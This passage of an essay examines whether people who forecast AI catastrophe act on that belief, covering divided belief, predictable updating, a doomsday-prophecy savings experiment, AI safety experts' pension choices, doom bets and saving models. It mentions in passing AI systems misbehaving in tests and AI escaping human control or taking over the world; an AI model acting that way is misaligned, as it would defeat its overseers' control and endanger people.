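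Levy thinks the content of a belief often explains more than the type of attitude. A pirate's map that says "30 paces from the big palm tree" is still a map, though hard to follow. The AI forecast is at least as vague, and its different versions call for opposite plans. Sudden extinction would make savings worthless, while a long boom followed by a gradual loss of control might make them more useful than ever. Someone can sincerely believe that one or the other will happen and have no idea what to do with her money. This explains the pension well, but it doesn't excuse deleting the email, because the forecast clearly bears on an AI safety bill.

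Levy also describes "shmeliefs", which begin as imaginative play and which people come to mistake for beliefs. He thinks some flat-Earthers and followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory are like this. When they doubt the exciting claim, they check a duller, related one that is well supported, and feel reassured. A fan of AI apocalypse stories could do this too, remembering that AI systems have misbehaved in tests when someone asks whether he truly expects a robot uprising. For Levy, the warning sign is that a person does nothing even when it is obvious what they should do if the claim is true.

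These accounts differ on what would happen if a friend put the writer's latest article next to the pension form and the MP's email.

| Account | What the writer does next |
|---|---|
| Insincerity | Nothing, since he never held the 10% |
| In-between belief | It depends on which dispositions he has |
| Alief | He answers the MP and goes on feeling calm |
| Fragmented belief | He sees the connection and answers the MP |
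| Acceptance | He keeps the pension, explains why, and answers the MP |
| Religious credence or shmelief | He agrees with every word of the article and changes nothing |

An experiment of this kind separates people who forgot to apply a belief from people who may not have one, and anyone can try it on themselves. It can't decide between all six, because several of them lead to the same behaviour.

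### Alarm that can be foreseen

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith describes his own divided belief. When someone at a picnic in 2013 mentioned the danger from AI, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later found the argument strong enough to take seriously and went to work at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, but he still couldn't picture the danger. Late one night he asked someone in the office kitchen how to imagine AI killing everyone, and the person answered "whirling knives".

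For a while Carlsmith treated his lack of fear as a sign that the argument might be wrong. He still thinks people who don't feel or act on what they claim to believe should ask why. But he now gives the lack of fear less weight, because people also fail to fear dangers that are real. Recruits know trenches are unpleasant but are still horrified when they reach one, and people who know they will die are still surprised by a bad medical scan. The researcher Katja Grace told him that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935.

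As a remedy, he proposes that a person's credence today should equal the average of the credences she might have later, each weighted by how likely she is to have it. So if she can already foresee that vivid evidence will alarm her, her credence today should reflect that.

Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, which did not exist when Carlsmith wrote, will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her credence now should be:

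0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

She can rationally predict that her credence will probably go up, because an 80% chance of an 8-point rise balances a 20% chance of a 32-point fall (0.8 × 8 = 0.2 × 32 = 6.4).

She makes a mistake if she says "about 10%" today because GPT-6 is a long way off and she feels nothing. She might try harder and guess, still without much feeling, that a scary-smart GPT-6 would raise her estimate to 20%, which gives 18% overall. But if seeing the system would actually raise it to 50%, she can lose money. Suppose she has a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, ignoring the difficulty of collecting. She agrees now to sell it for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, since she expects to value it at $20 by then. If that happens, she will have to sell for $30 a ticket she now values at $50.

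Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake in his own report. His 5% estimate assumed a 65% chance that someone would build the relevant systems by 2070, so it implied a risk of only about 8% once they existed. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that when he faced such a system. If he had expected to say 20% at that point, for example, he should have said at least 13% from the start.

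The same rule limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. If the woman with the pension thought there was a 60% chance of her 5% becoming 10%, her average future credence would be at least 6%, and she should say 6% now. Someone with a very low estimate should see almost no chance of becoming worried later. Carlsmith takes a figure of 0.00002%, or one in five million, from Thorstad. Thorstad has since called it too generous and doubts that it makes sense to estimate the risk at all. Someone who held that figure should see at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%.

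Some fears that we can foresee are not evidence of danger. A woman with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on board, but she shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. Carlsmith trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen the systems by then, though he calls this a judgement call. He would also trust a future self who was less afraid.

A predictable rise can also be small. In an example from Grace, people in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill them, so their risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. Other forecasts should make people calmer as time passes. Someone who expects a 1% risk of catastrophe each year for the next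 24 years, and none after that, starts with a total risk of about 21% and should lower it a little after every year without one.

The writer fails this test if he would say 10% at his desk and 1% over dinner. Every evening he can be sure that his credence will be ten times higher the next morning, but the rule allows at most a 10% chance of that. Carlsmith admits that his own worry rises and falls from day to day. A commenter on the essay calculated that a consistent reasoner should have less than a 0.5% chance of swinging from 20% to 30% and back ten times in a row. Grace suggests that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once and answer from that part. If she is right, the writer should estimate the probability once, with all the evidence in front of him, and use that number both at his desk and at dinner.

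### Other people's calm

The people around us have a lot to do with what feels credible. In late January 2020, a Londoner was having drinks with colleagues in a Westminster pub when one of them, an accomplished government economist, said that people were overreacting to the new virus in China, as they had to SARS. Several others agreed. The Londoner had a half-formed thought that even a small chance of a big pandemic might justify a strong reaction, because underreacting would do far more harm than overreacting. But the Londoner kept quiet and felt a little reassured. A few weeks later, a housemate began carrying crates of tinned food up to his room, and everyone else in the house rolled their eyes.

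That half-formed thought would have been correct even if the virus had died out. The colleagues' calm was evidence too, but weaker than it seemed. Suppose the Londoner initially thought a pandemic was 10% likely, and that a colleague would sound calm 95% of the time if no pandemic was coming and 80% of the time if one was. Six calm colleagues who had each thought about it independently should lower the Londoner's estimate to about 4%. If five of them were only agreeing with the economist, the estimate should fall only to between 8% and 9%. By saying nothing, the Londoner made the group look more unanimous than it was, and may have reassured somebody else who had doubts.

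Alarm can spread through a friendship in much the same way. An essayist in the magazine The Point had read several books about the dangers of AI and found it easy to treat them as intellectual exercises. Then a friend, who had left medical school to research pandemics and AI, said on the phone that he saw roughly a 10% chance of extinction within a decade and was considering not saving for retirement. The essayist's stomach tightened. Despite distrusting many people who worry about AI, the essayist decided to defer to this friend, who knew more about the laboratories and had often been right when they disagreed.

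Deferring to a well-informed friend is reasonable. But his figure came partly from talking to AI researchers, so anyone who has already taken account of surveys of AI researchers may count the same opinions twice. The friend mainly got the essayist to take seriously a number that had been in print for years.

### Hume's backgammon

The essayist raised the estimate, could see nothing one person could do about it, and went for a run. The Point compares this with David Hume, who reasoned himself into doubting whether the external world exists and then played backgammon. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume reports that after three or four hours of dinner, games and conversation, his doubts seemed so cold and strained that he couldn't bring himself to return to them.

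Carrying on with ordinary life was a good answer to Hume's doubts about the external world, because he had no better plan whether or not it existed, and no future observation would settle the question. The AI forecast is different because it concerns particular decades, new evidence about it keeps arriving, and some decisions should depend on whether the risk is 10% or nearly zero. Hume also didn't think that playing backgammon had refuted his arguments. Similarly, a pleasant evening may make a catastrophe feel impossible without making it any less likely.

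### When the division is a fault

The writer's pension decision was reasonable. His 10% is well below the break-even probability of most long-term plans, so he would have filled in the form the same way even if he had been terrified. Deleting the email was a mistake. A reply would have taken ten minutes, and his opinion of the bill depends directly on the credence he defends all day at work. He failed to apply his evidence to a decision it was relevant to, which is a fault whether the cause was a fragmented mind, a working premise he stretched too far, or a belief he holds only at the office.

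It can be right to stop thinking about the danger after the decisions are made. By February 2023 the Londoner from the pub was waking most mornings with a sense of doom, and often looked out over the rooftops and pictured swarms of killer drones. The Londoner suspected that dark winter days and uncertain funding were partly to blame. Picturing the drones gave no information about whether they would ever come. Carlsmith is interested in making the future feel real, but he warns that making doom vivid isn't always productive, and he treats staying motivated and free of depression as a separate skill. If the writer has settled on a credence, gone through the decisions that depend on it, and noted what news would make him reconsider them, he can stop thinking about the danger and enjoy his dinner.

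He can't claim this defence if he has avoided going through them. Levy mentions the familiar self-deceiver who insists that his wife is faithful despite compelling evidence that she isn't. Someone who gives catastrophe a 10% chance, works for a company that she thinks is making it more likely, and changes the subject whenever a friend asks about her job may be doing something similar. She might have excellent reasons to stay, but she won't find out until she considers whether to stay with that 10% chance in mind.

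## What do people who expect catastrophe do with their money and their lives?

Paul Bloom could only guess whether the cheerful professor lived as if his own forecast were false. In May 2011, four economists could test more directly whether followers of an American radio preacher acted on their belief that the world would end on the 21st of that month. The economists offered them money that would arrive after that date.

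### Five dollars before Judgment Day

Harold Camping, president of Family Radio, a Christian network with 164 stations and relays in the United States, predicted that the saved would rise to heaven on 21 May 2011, everyone else would suffer five months of chaos, and God would destroy the world in October. He had worked out the date from the Bible, partly by placing Noah's flood in 4990 BC and adding 7,000 years. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars publicizing the prediction, and reporters found believers who were running down their bank accounts or closing their businesses.

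Stories like these don't show whether the typical follower believed the prophecy. People may profess a belief to please their friends, and reporters look for extreme cases. In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) used money to test belief because, according to Camping's prophecy, it would be of no use to anyone after 21 May.

The economists set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, on two Sundays shortly before the date. Each volunteer received $5 in cash, looked at a picture of 50 balls marked with sums from $1 to $500, and circled every sum they would rather have in four weeks than another $5 today. A coin toss decided whether the choice would count. If it did, a researcher drew one of the balls from a bag. Volunteers who had circled the sum on that ball got a cheque for it, dated four weeks ahead, and the others got a cheque for $5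 at once.

Nobody could gain by bluffing, because the circles affected only which cheque a volunteer received, not the sum on the ball. A man who privately expected to be able to spend the money in June, but circled nothing to look devout, risked getting $5 instead of $300. The volunteers also made their choices in private, so he had little audience to impress.

The lowest sum a person circles is a clue to how strongly she believes the prophecy. If she is perfectly patient and gives it a 50% chance of coming true, she should want at least $10, because an even chance of being around to spend $10 is worth $5. If she gives it 80%, she should want at least $25. But people also dislike waiting, so to estimate how much of the demand came from impatience, the economists ran the same experiment at a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists share much of the Camping followers' theology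 and expect Judgment Day soon, but they believe no one can know the date.

The median of the 29 Adventists would wait four weeks for $7 rather than take $5 today. Nearly all of the 23 Camping followers in the analysis preferred $5 today to any later sum on offer, and the only one who would accept less than $500 wanted $200. If $7 in four weeks is worth $5 now to a person who expects the world to carry on, then $500 in four weeks is worth about $357 now. A follower who prefers $5 today to $500 in four weeks must therefore think there is at most a 1.4% chance of being able to spend the $500. She must be at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy, which fits the survey, where most followers said they were certain.

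The experiment also varied how much money volunteers gave up by acting on the belief. The choice had a 50% chance of counting for some volunteers and a 6% chance for the rest. Someone willing to accept any sum above $5 could expect $79 if her choice counted, so refusing all those sums because the world was about to end cost about $37 on average in the first group and less than $5 in the second. If the followers believed partly because belief was comforting and cheap, fewer of them should have refused in the first group. The two groups' answers did not differ noticeably. *The economics of faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of the study, likewise describes the beliefs as extreme, sincere and unresponsive to price.

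With 23 people, though, the study could have detected only a large difference, and $37 is little to give up for a belief that may save your soul. About half of those approached refused to go on after reading the consent form. Some thought the exercise was too much like gambling, or like work on the Sabbath, so the economists suspect that they lost some of the strictest believers. Ethics rules stopped them from offering sums large enough to seem coercive, so nobody knows what the followers would have done for $500,000. A follower with a few doubts might also have turned down $500 because she didn't want to bet against God. Keeping her answers private wouldn't have removed that worry, since she would expect God to see them.

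Even so, the result counts against the easy assumption that people who announce the end of the world never mean it.

### Why the same test would fail for AI

The method worked because Camping had named a day and his followers were almost sure of it. People who worry about AI have more in common with the Adventists, who on average gave Judgment Day about a 40% chance of coming within their lifetimes but still accepted $7 in four weeks over $5 now. Their choice was consistent with their belief, because a 40% risk spread evenly over 40 years is about 0.1% in any four weeks. That should add only about half a cent to the amount they would want in place of $5 now.

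A 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within a decade works out to about 0.08% over four weeks. Even someone who sees a 50% chance of human extinction within five years faces only a 1% risk in the next four weeks, and should ask for an extra five cents to wait. Ordinary impatience added two dollars to the typical Adventist's price, so those five cents would be too small to detect. Any test of his sincerity has to involve a decision that plays out over years, such as saving for a pension.

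Setting a date also meant that Camping's prophecy could fail in public. Augenblick and colleagues collected 1,538 messages from a forum for followers. Two hours after the predicted moment, the forum's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay moving it to midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, another member pointed out that nobody had allowed for daylight saving time. The revisions went on until Camping announced on 23 May that the judgment had happened "spiritually". A forecast that gives AI a 10% chance of ending the world by 2036 can't fail like this, because it also implies a 90% chance that AI won't.

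### Six experts and their pensions

In November 2026 Business Insider asked six AI safety specialists how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and whether this had changed how they saved and invested. Ημέρα, a newspaper on the Greek island of Zakynthos, describes their answers in detail in *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026), and the Indian newspaper Mint reports the same estimates.

| Expert | Estimate | Period | Conduct |
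|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% chance of extinction unless humanity changes course | Next century | Pays the maximum into his pension, avoids luxuries, won't invest directly in frontier AI laboratories |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction | His lifetime, with most of the risk in the next 2 to 20 years | Plans for retirement much as he would anyway; has made profitable investments based on his views about AI |
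| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Over 50% chance of extinction | Next ten years | Has paid nothing into his pension for about ten years |
| David Krueger, Evitable | Over 50% chance of extinction | Possibly within five years | Spends no time on retirement planning, has chosen not to have children, has turned down lucrative jobs |
| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction, including 5% in the next few years | Next several decades | Saves more than before; holds shares in AI data-centre and chip companies, with about half his portfolio in global index funds |
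| Andreas Kirsch, formerly Google DeepMind | A disaster on the scale of Covid-19 is quite likely without adequate precautions; extinction is possible | Five years for the disaster | Invests conservatively and has changed nothing |

Yampolskiy gives the highest estimate of the chance of extinction, 99.9%, yet he saves as much as he can. The two people who have given up on pensions have estimates in the middle of the range. Yampolskiy says he saves for the remaining 0.1%, because "in that scenario I would prefer not to be poor". His case for saving is stronger than he makes it sound. If the risk were spread evenly over a century, it would be about 7% a year, and he would have a 25% chance of reaching a pension 20 years away.

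The same 7% a year gives an even chance of extinction within ten years, close to the figure Soares gives. Two men whose forecasts imply a similar risk for the next decade have therefore made opposite decisions about their pensions. (Yampolskiy may not think the risk is spread evenly, but if he expects it to come early, the contrast is sharper.)

The savers differ from the others slightly more in when they expect catastrophe than in how likely they think it is. Soares and Krueger, who are not among the savers, both expect the danger within ten years. But Mowshowitz, who puts the probability of catastrophe at 70%, places most of that in the next two to 20 years and still plans for old age, because it gives him and his family security. Gleave's worry has led him to save more, because he thinks very capable AI could take away his income from work long before it killed anyone. If AI turns out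 to matter less than he expects, he will lose money on his shares but have many working years to earn it back.

To guess from someone's pension how likely they think a catastrophe is, you would also need to know about their family, wealth, job prospects and the kind of future they expect. Someone may have no pension savings because they are optimistic about AI. According to Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, a Swedish report on the same interviews, Elon Musk told people early in 2026 not to worry about retirement savings, saying AI would make everyone so rich that there is no point in putting money aside.

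Business Insider warned that these six don't necessarily represent AI researchers in general. A magazine chose them, and they all work or have worked on a subject that attracts worried people. Their examples are enough to disprove the claim that anyone with a high estimate must stop saving, but they can't show how many worried people save.

### What Soares and Yudkowsky gave up

Soares became the best-known case after a podcast interview in October. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that he still has the 401(k), an American workplace pension, from his time at Google, but stopped paying into it about ten years ago. His present estimate therefore can't fully explain the decision to stop.

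Soares and Yudkowsky confirm in *What does it do to your daily life*, on the website for their book, that neither of them pays into a 401(k), but they add that this "isn't very informative". Their investments have done well enough that they could retire tomorrow and be financially fine, even if the world lasted into their old age. They risk very little by not contributing, but the woman with the pension would risk a great deal if she copied them, because she is 35 and has no comparable savings.

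Their careers are better evidence. Soares left the technology industry in 2014 for a job that paid a third of his old salary. Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, when he was about 20, and has worked on the problem ever since. Krueger has also turned down a great deal of money. People rarely make such sacrifices unless they take the danger seriously. But Soares's pay cut doesn't show whether he puts the risk at 50% or 20%. Someone who put it at 5% and thought she could help reduce it might do the same, because a 5% risk to eight billion people is still an enormous problem.

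Others have rearranged more of their lives. Rob Price interviewed people in and around the AI industry for a Business Insider report, which the Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026) later translated in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*. One of them, a young safety researcher Price calls Henry, saw about a 50% chance that AI would threaten everyone's survival within a few years. Henry had given up dating to concentrate on his work, and he gave a third of his income to AI safety charities. In his spare time he was planning a shelter against engineered diseases. He would buy a tent made for growing plants, keep the air pressure inside higher than outside so that germs couldn't drift in, stack filters in front of the air intake, and store three years of food, all for less than $10,000.

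Henry's shelter would help only in a pandemic that some people can wait out, which is a narrower forecast than the one he gave. A tent would presumably not protect him from an AI that had taken control of the world. His donations address every version of the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Price that he had less money each year than the year before. Others in the report had turned to wild parties or hard drugs to live more intensely. That is consistent with expecting little time, but many people do the same without expecting a catastrophe.

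People in some workplaces seem to share a view. In 2022 an alignment researcher told the Londoner from the Westminster pub that nobody at his organisation paid more than the minimum into a pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. When the Londoner published this story, readers who shared the worry replied that they were still paying into theirs. Another reader regretted every contribution after seeing Google's Gemini 1.5, which newer models have long since overtaken. Colleagues influence one another, so in an office where nobody saves, most people may be copying one colleague's decision.

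In Mint's *‘I don't save for retirement now’*, Soares argues that humanity has always lived with plague and war, and that "you do what you can and then you live a good life". He doesn't recommend spending the remaining years panicking or on a spree.

### The fear of nuclear war

The Cold War offers evidence of what a whole population does when it half expects a disaster, which a few dozen people who talk to journalists can't provide. It also resembles the AI case more closely than Camping's prophecy does, because nuclear war had no date and most people thought it was well short of certain.

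In 1986 the economist Joel Slemrod found that Americans tended to save less when the Doomsday Clock was closer to midnight. A group of scientists sets the clock to show how close they think the world is to catastrophe. Slemrod later found that saving also tended to be lower in countries where more people expected a world war. In 1993 he and the political scientist Bruce Russett again linked fear of nuclear war to lower saving, this time using survey answers from individuals.

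These results suggest that ordinary people respond to an undated risk, although they can't establish that fear caused the low saving. Years of international tension differ from calmer years in many other ways, including inflation and government spending. In a survey, people who feel gloomy about their own finances may also feel gloomy about world peace. But the pattern matches what expected value predicts. A small yearly risk makes the distant future a little less likely, so saving for it becomes a little less attractive, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to empty their account.

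Daniel Ellsberg worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, before he became famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers. He later recalled that he and some of his colleagues hadn't joined RAND's generous retirement plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. Ellsberg died in 2023, aged 92. His long life doesn't prove that he misjudged the odds around 1960, when he knew more about them than almost anyone, but by not joining he risked about a quarter of a century of old age without that pension.

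Research reportedly finds that patients with fatal diagnoses make only moderate changes to how they give, invest and spend, apart from their medical bills. If a fatal diagnosis has so little effect on people's finances, an unchanged pension is weak evidence of whether someone sincerely gives AI a 10% chance of killing them.

### Betting on the end of the world

The economists Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan have challenged people who predict an AI catastrophe to back the prediction with money. Cowen suggests betting on a fall in share prices, or buying assets that gain when markets swing sharply. The argument is that pessimists who won't do this can't be very confident.

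An ordinary bet on extinction is useless to the person who predicts it, because she will be dead if she wins. Caplan and Yudkowsky avoided this problem by having Caplan, the sceptic, pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists in 2030. The bet is in effect a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation.

Whether this is a good deal for Yudkowsky depends on his credence and on what else he could do with the money. If he could earn 2% a year above inflation, his $100 would grow to about $129 by 2030. Write p for the probability of doom before then. He breaks even when his expected repayment equals that sum:

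(1 − p) × $200 = $129

This gives p = 35%. The answer is quite sensitive to the interest rate.

| Return available elsewhere, above inflation | Chance of doom at which the borrower breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

Someone paying 20% on a credit card should accept Caplan's terms even if she thinks AI is harmless, because they amount to a cheap loan. Someone who can earn 2% and sincerely gives doom a 10% chance should refuse them. She would break even by repaying about $144, and a complete sceptic would break even at $129, so believing the 10% forecast adds only $15 to the fair repayment over 13 years. A bet on Caplan's terms can therefore test the sincerity only of people who claim to be much more pessimistic than most AI researchers.

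Those people ought to find a larger bet more tempting. At a credence of 95%, Yudkowsky should expect to repay only $10 of the $200, so he might want to borrow a million dollars on the same terms. But he would have trouble finding a lender. A borrower gains from such a loan only by spending it before the end comes, and if the end doesn't come, he owes two million dollars that he doesn't have. The more sincerely he expects catastrophe, the worse a credit risk he is. Soares and Yudkowsky imagine asking a bank for a 30-year loan to spend on warning the world or on luxuries, and explaining that they expect to be dead before repayment. No bank would agree, and they aren't willing to lie about their plans.

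Bets on the stock market have other problems. Suppose a woman bets in 2026 that AI will wreck the economy by 2030. If AI makes companies richer until 2031 and then escapes control in 2032, she will have lost her money before being proved right. Many people who fear AI expect a boom before the disaster, which is why Gleave owns shares in chip makers instead of betting against them. Even if the disaster arrives by 2030, the woman's winnings may be worthless, or the people who owe them may be gone.

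Odd financial behaviour can also damage the cause it is meant to support. A campaigner who wants a minister to regulate AI will be asked whether she saves for retirement. If she says yes, the minister may doubt that she believes her own warnings. But if she says she has cashed in her pension and remortgaged her house, he may think she is a crank, so she has a reason to look conventional whatever she believes.

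For these reasons, a refusal is only weak evidence of insincerity. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 90% of insincere doomsayers and 80% of sincere ones would turn down a bet like Caplan's. An observer who began with a 50% credence that a particular doomsayer was sincere should lower it to 47% after a refusal and raise it to 67% after an acceptance. On these figures, Yudkowsky's acceptance is stronger evidence about his sincerity than a refusal would have been, though $100 is so little that the publicity may have been worth more to him than the money.

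Bets about nearer events avoid most of these difficulties. If a pessimist expects AI systems to do most of the research at leading laboratories by the end of 2028, and a sceptic doesn't, they can bet on it now and both expect to be alive to settle the bet. A win for the pessimist wouldn't prove that a catastrophe is coming, since people might keep control of such systems. But a pessimist who kept losing bets on the steps leading to catastrophe would have good reason to lower her estimate of its probability.

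## How much should one save, borrow and spend?

Nate Soares and Adam Gleave both think AI could kill everyone, but Soares stopped paying into a pension, while Gleave saves more than he used to. Economists' standard model of saving explains part of the difference. In that model, a chance of extinction is one more reason to prefer money now, but most forecasts of that chance justify only a small change in saving. A saver also has to allow for futures in which she survives and AI has taken her job or made everybody rich.

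### The risk per year

To compare a forecast with an interest rate, she has to turn it into a yearly rate. If P is the probability of catastrophe within T years, and the danger is constant, the annual hazard h is:

h = −ln(1 − P) ÷ T

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A risk of 10% over ten years is about 1.05% a year, and 50% over ten years is about 6.9%. Dividing 50% by ten gives 5% a year, which is too low, because ten years at 5% add up to only a 40% risk. (In the 50% case, the chance of catastrophe in any single year is 6.7%, slightly below the rate of 6.9%, because the formula applies the danger at every moment and a catastrophe can happen only once.)

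The woman with the pension gives catastrophe a 5% chance, or about 0.16% a year over the 32 years until she can draw her money in 2058. A hazard of 1.05% is roughly the yearly risk of death for a British woman in her late sixties.

She also has to make an assumption about the risk after the forecast period. If a danger of 10% a decade continued until 2058, the total risk would be 29%. If people solved the problem within ten years, the total would stay at 10%. Two people who agree about the risk over the next decade can therefore disagree about how much to save in a pension.

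### Why danger works like impatience

In the standard model, a person chooses how fast her spending will grow over her life:

g = σ × (r − ρ − h)

- g is the yearly growth in her planned spending, for as long as she survives.
- σ is her willingness to move spending between years when there is something to gain from it.
- r is the interest rate after inflation.
- ρ is her ordinary impatience, the yearly rate at which she discounts future enjoyment.
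- h is the annual hazard.

This rearranges a formula that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* to study what investors expect from AI. The hazard and ordinary impatience enter it in the same way, because a future pound is worth less to her if she may not live to spend it, just as it is if she doesn't want to wait for it.

Suppose r is 3%, ρ is 1% and σ is 1. A σ of 1 means logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of spending adds the same amount of enjoyment. With no risk of catastrophe, she plans to increase her spending by 2% a year. With a hazard of 1.05%, she plans to increase it by only 0.95% a year, and with a hazard of 6.9%, she plans to reduce it by 4.9% a year.

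The table applies this to a 50-year plan in which the danger ends when the forecast period does. The last column shows how much extra money she would need each year to make up for ignoring the risk altogether, if she spends £30,000 a year.

| Forecast | Spending at the start, compared with no risk | Spending after the danger ends | Yearly cost of ignoring the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% over 32 years | 3.3% higher | 1.9% lower | £5 |
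| 10% over ten years | 9.6% higher | 1.3% lower | £12 |
| 50% over ten years | 80% higher | 10% lower | £620 |

Someone who believes the 10% forecast but never adjusts her pension loses the equivalent of about one lunch a year. The loss is small because she will probably live to spend the money, and a pound in old age brings nearly as much enjoyment as a pound today. At 50% the mistake is more serious, but correcting it would mean spending 80% more, which few people can do without borrowing.

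People seem to change how much they save when their life expectancy changes. Chow and colleagues describe a study in Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives. In another Malawian study, people invested more in crops and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic ideas about how long they would live. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. All of these people expected the world to outlast them, so some may have been saving for their children. Expecting extinction would remove that reason too, so the effect on saving could be larger.

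### Two periods and a rule of thumb

A simpler example shows how far a high risk should cut saving. Suppose the woman has £100,000 to divide between now and old age, earns no interest and will have no other income later. She survives to old age with probability s. With logarithmic utility, she maximises:

ln(spending now) + s × ln(spending later)

She divides her money best when moving one more pound from one period to the other would gain her nothing. This happens when she spends s times as much later as she does now, so she saves s ÷ (1 + s) of her money.

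Denkenberger (2025), in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, proposes a rule that needs no such formula. It concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A saver estimates the probability that it will not arrive before she retires, then saves that percentage of what she would otherwise have saved. If the normal amount is half her money, and catastrophe is the only kind of transformative AI she expects, the two methods compare like this:

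| Probability of reaching old age | Share saved in the two-period model | Share saved under Denkenberger's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 47.4% | 45% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 25% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 5% |

In the model, the best amount to save is higher than under Denkenberger's rule at every level of risk, because someone who saved little would be very poor if she survived, and each extra pound would then matter a lot to her. Denkenberger's initial calculations also pointed to saving somewhat more than his rule does.

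The two methods differ much more for someone who expects transformative AI but thinks people will probably survive it. Suppose she gives it a 60% chance of arriving before she retires, including a 10% chance that it kills everyone. Under Denkenberger's rule she saves 40% of the normal amount. In the model, where only death matters, she saves 95% of it. The methods disagree only about the 50% of futures in which transformative AI arrives and she is alive. Denkenberger's rule gives no weight to savings in those futures because everyone might be extremely wealthy, although he makes an exception for people who expect AI to take their jobs soon. He published the rule as a rough draft, and when a commenter pointed him to a detailed financial model by Joel Becker, he agreed that Becker's model was far better.

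Another commenter, Dylan Richardson, questioned saving for a distant retirement at all. He argued that if a person is only a chain of connected memories and traits, the pensioner of 2058 is almost a stranger, and saving for her is a kind of charity. This argument supports a higher ρ, but it would be just as strong without AI.

### If machines make everyone rich

Elon Musk goes further than Denkenberger's rule, advising people not to worry about saving for a retirement 10 or 20 years away. According to *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he expects AI to surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and robots to outnumber people. Goods, education and medical care would then be so plentiful that a person's standard of living would no longer depend on wages or savings.

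In the two-period model, such a future has the same effect on saving as extinction, since savings are useless in both. If the woman thinks there is a 50% chance that Musk is right, she should save a third of her money instead of half. She should save less than a tenth only if she is more than about 89% sure. Wrongly believing him would also hurt her more than wrongly doubting him.

According to RNZ's *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?* (2026), Musk said that saving will be irrelevant "if any of the things that we've said are true". This claim is too strong, because machines could produce plenty without everyone getting a share. According to Fortune (2026), the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla made this point in an essay that treats creating abundance and finding the political will to distribute it fairly as separate problems.

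Allison Schrager replied in a Bloomberg column, *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026), which The Straits Times reprinted as *AI may be useful, but you still need to save for retirement*. If AI resembles railways or electricity, she argues, it will make people richer without an abrupt jump in growth, which averaged just under 2% a year between 1850 and 1929. Share prices would rise, but probably not enough to make up for how little Americans save. If AI is more powerful and cures cancer, people will live longer and need money for more years, and human carers will probably cost more. If AI disappoints, the market could fall and take years to recover. Schrager grants that Musk would be right if AI killed everyone, but thinks this possibility shouldn't decide anyone's retirement strategy. That is sound advice if the chance of AI killing everyone is 5% or 10%, but a 50% chance over a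 decade should affect how much a person saves, even though it doesn't justify saving nothing.

Olivia Mitchell, a pension specialist at the Wharton School, was blunter. She called Musk's advice risky and potentially financially damaging, according to the Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn't a Retirement Strategy* (2026). Many Americans have little to fall back on, since only 55% of adults in a Federal Reserve survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites had enough put aside to cover three months of expenses.

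### If AI takes the job first

In a future between extinction and abundance, AI could do most paid work while its owners collect the income and everyone else lives on their savings and whatever the state provides. Savings would then be worth more to her than in an ordinary retirement.

Suppose two people each have 100 to divide between now and later. In an ordinary future, each would receive another 40 later, and if that future were certain, the best amount to save would be 30. Both give extinction a 10% chance, but they disagree about what happens if humanity survives.

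| Future | Later income without savings | Probability for the optimist | Probability for the worried worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retirement | 40 | 60% | 50% |
| Abundance shared by everyone | More than anyone needs | 20% | 5% |
| Job loss with little support | 10 | 10% | 35% |
| Extinction | None | 10% | 10% |
| **Best amount to save** | | **22** | **33** |

The optimist should save about a quarter less than usual, and the worried worker a tenth more. These numbers are invented, but they show that knowing someone's probability of extinction isn't enough to determine even whether they should save more or less. If the worried worker raised her probability of extinction to 50% and cut her other probabilities in proportion, her best amount would fall to 17, which is still more than half the normal sum.

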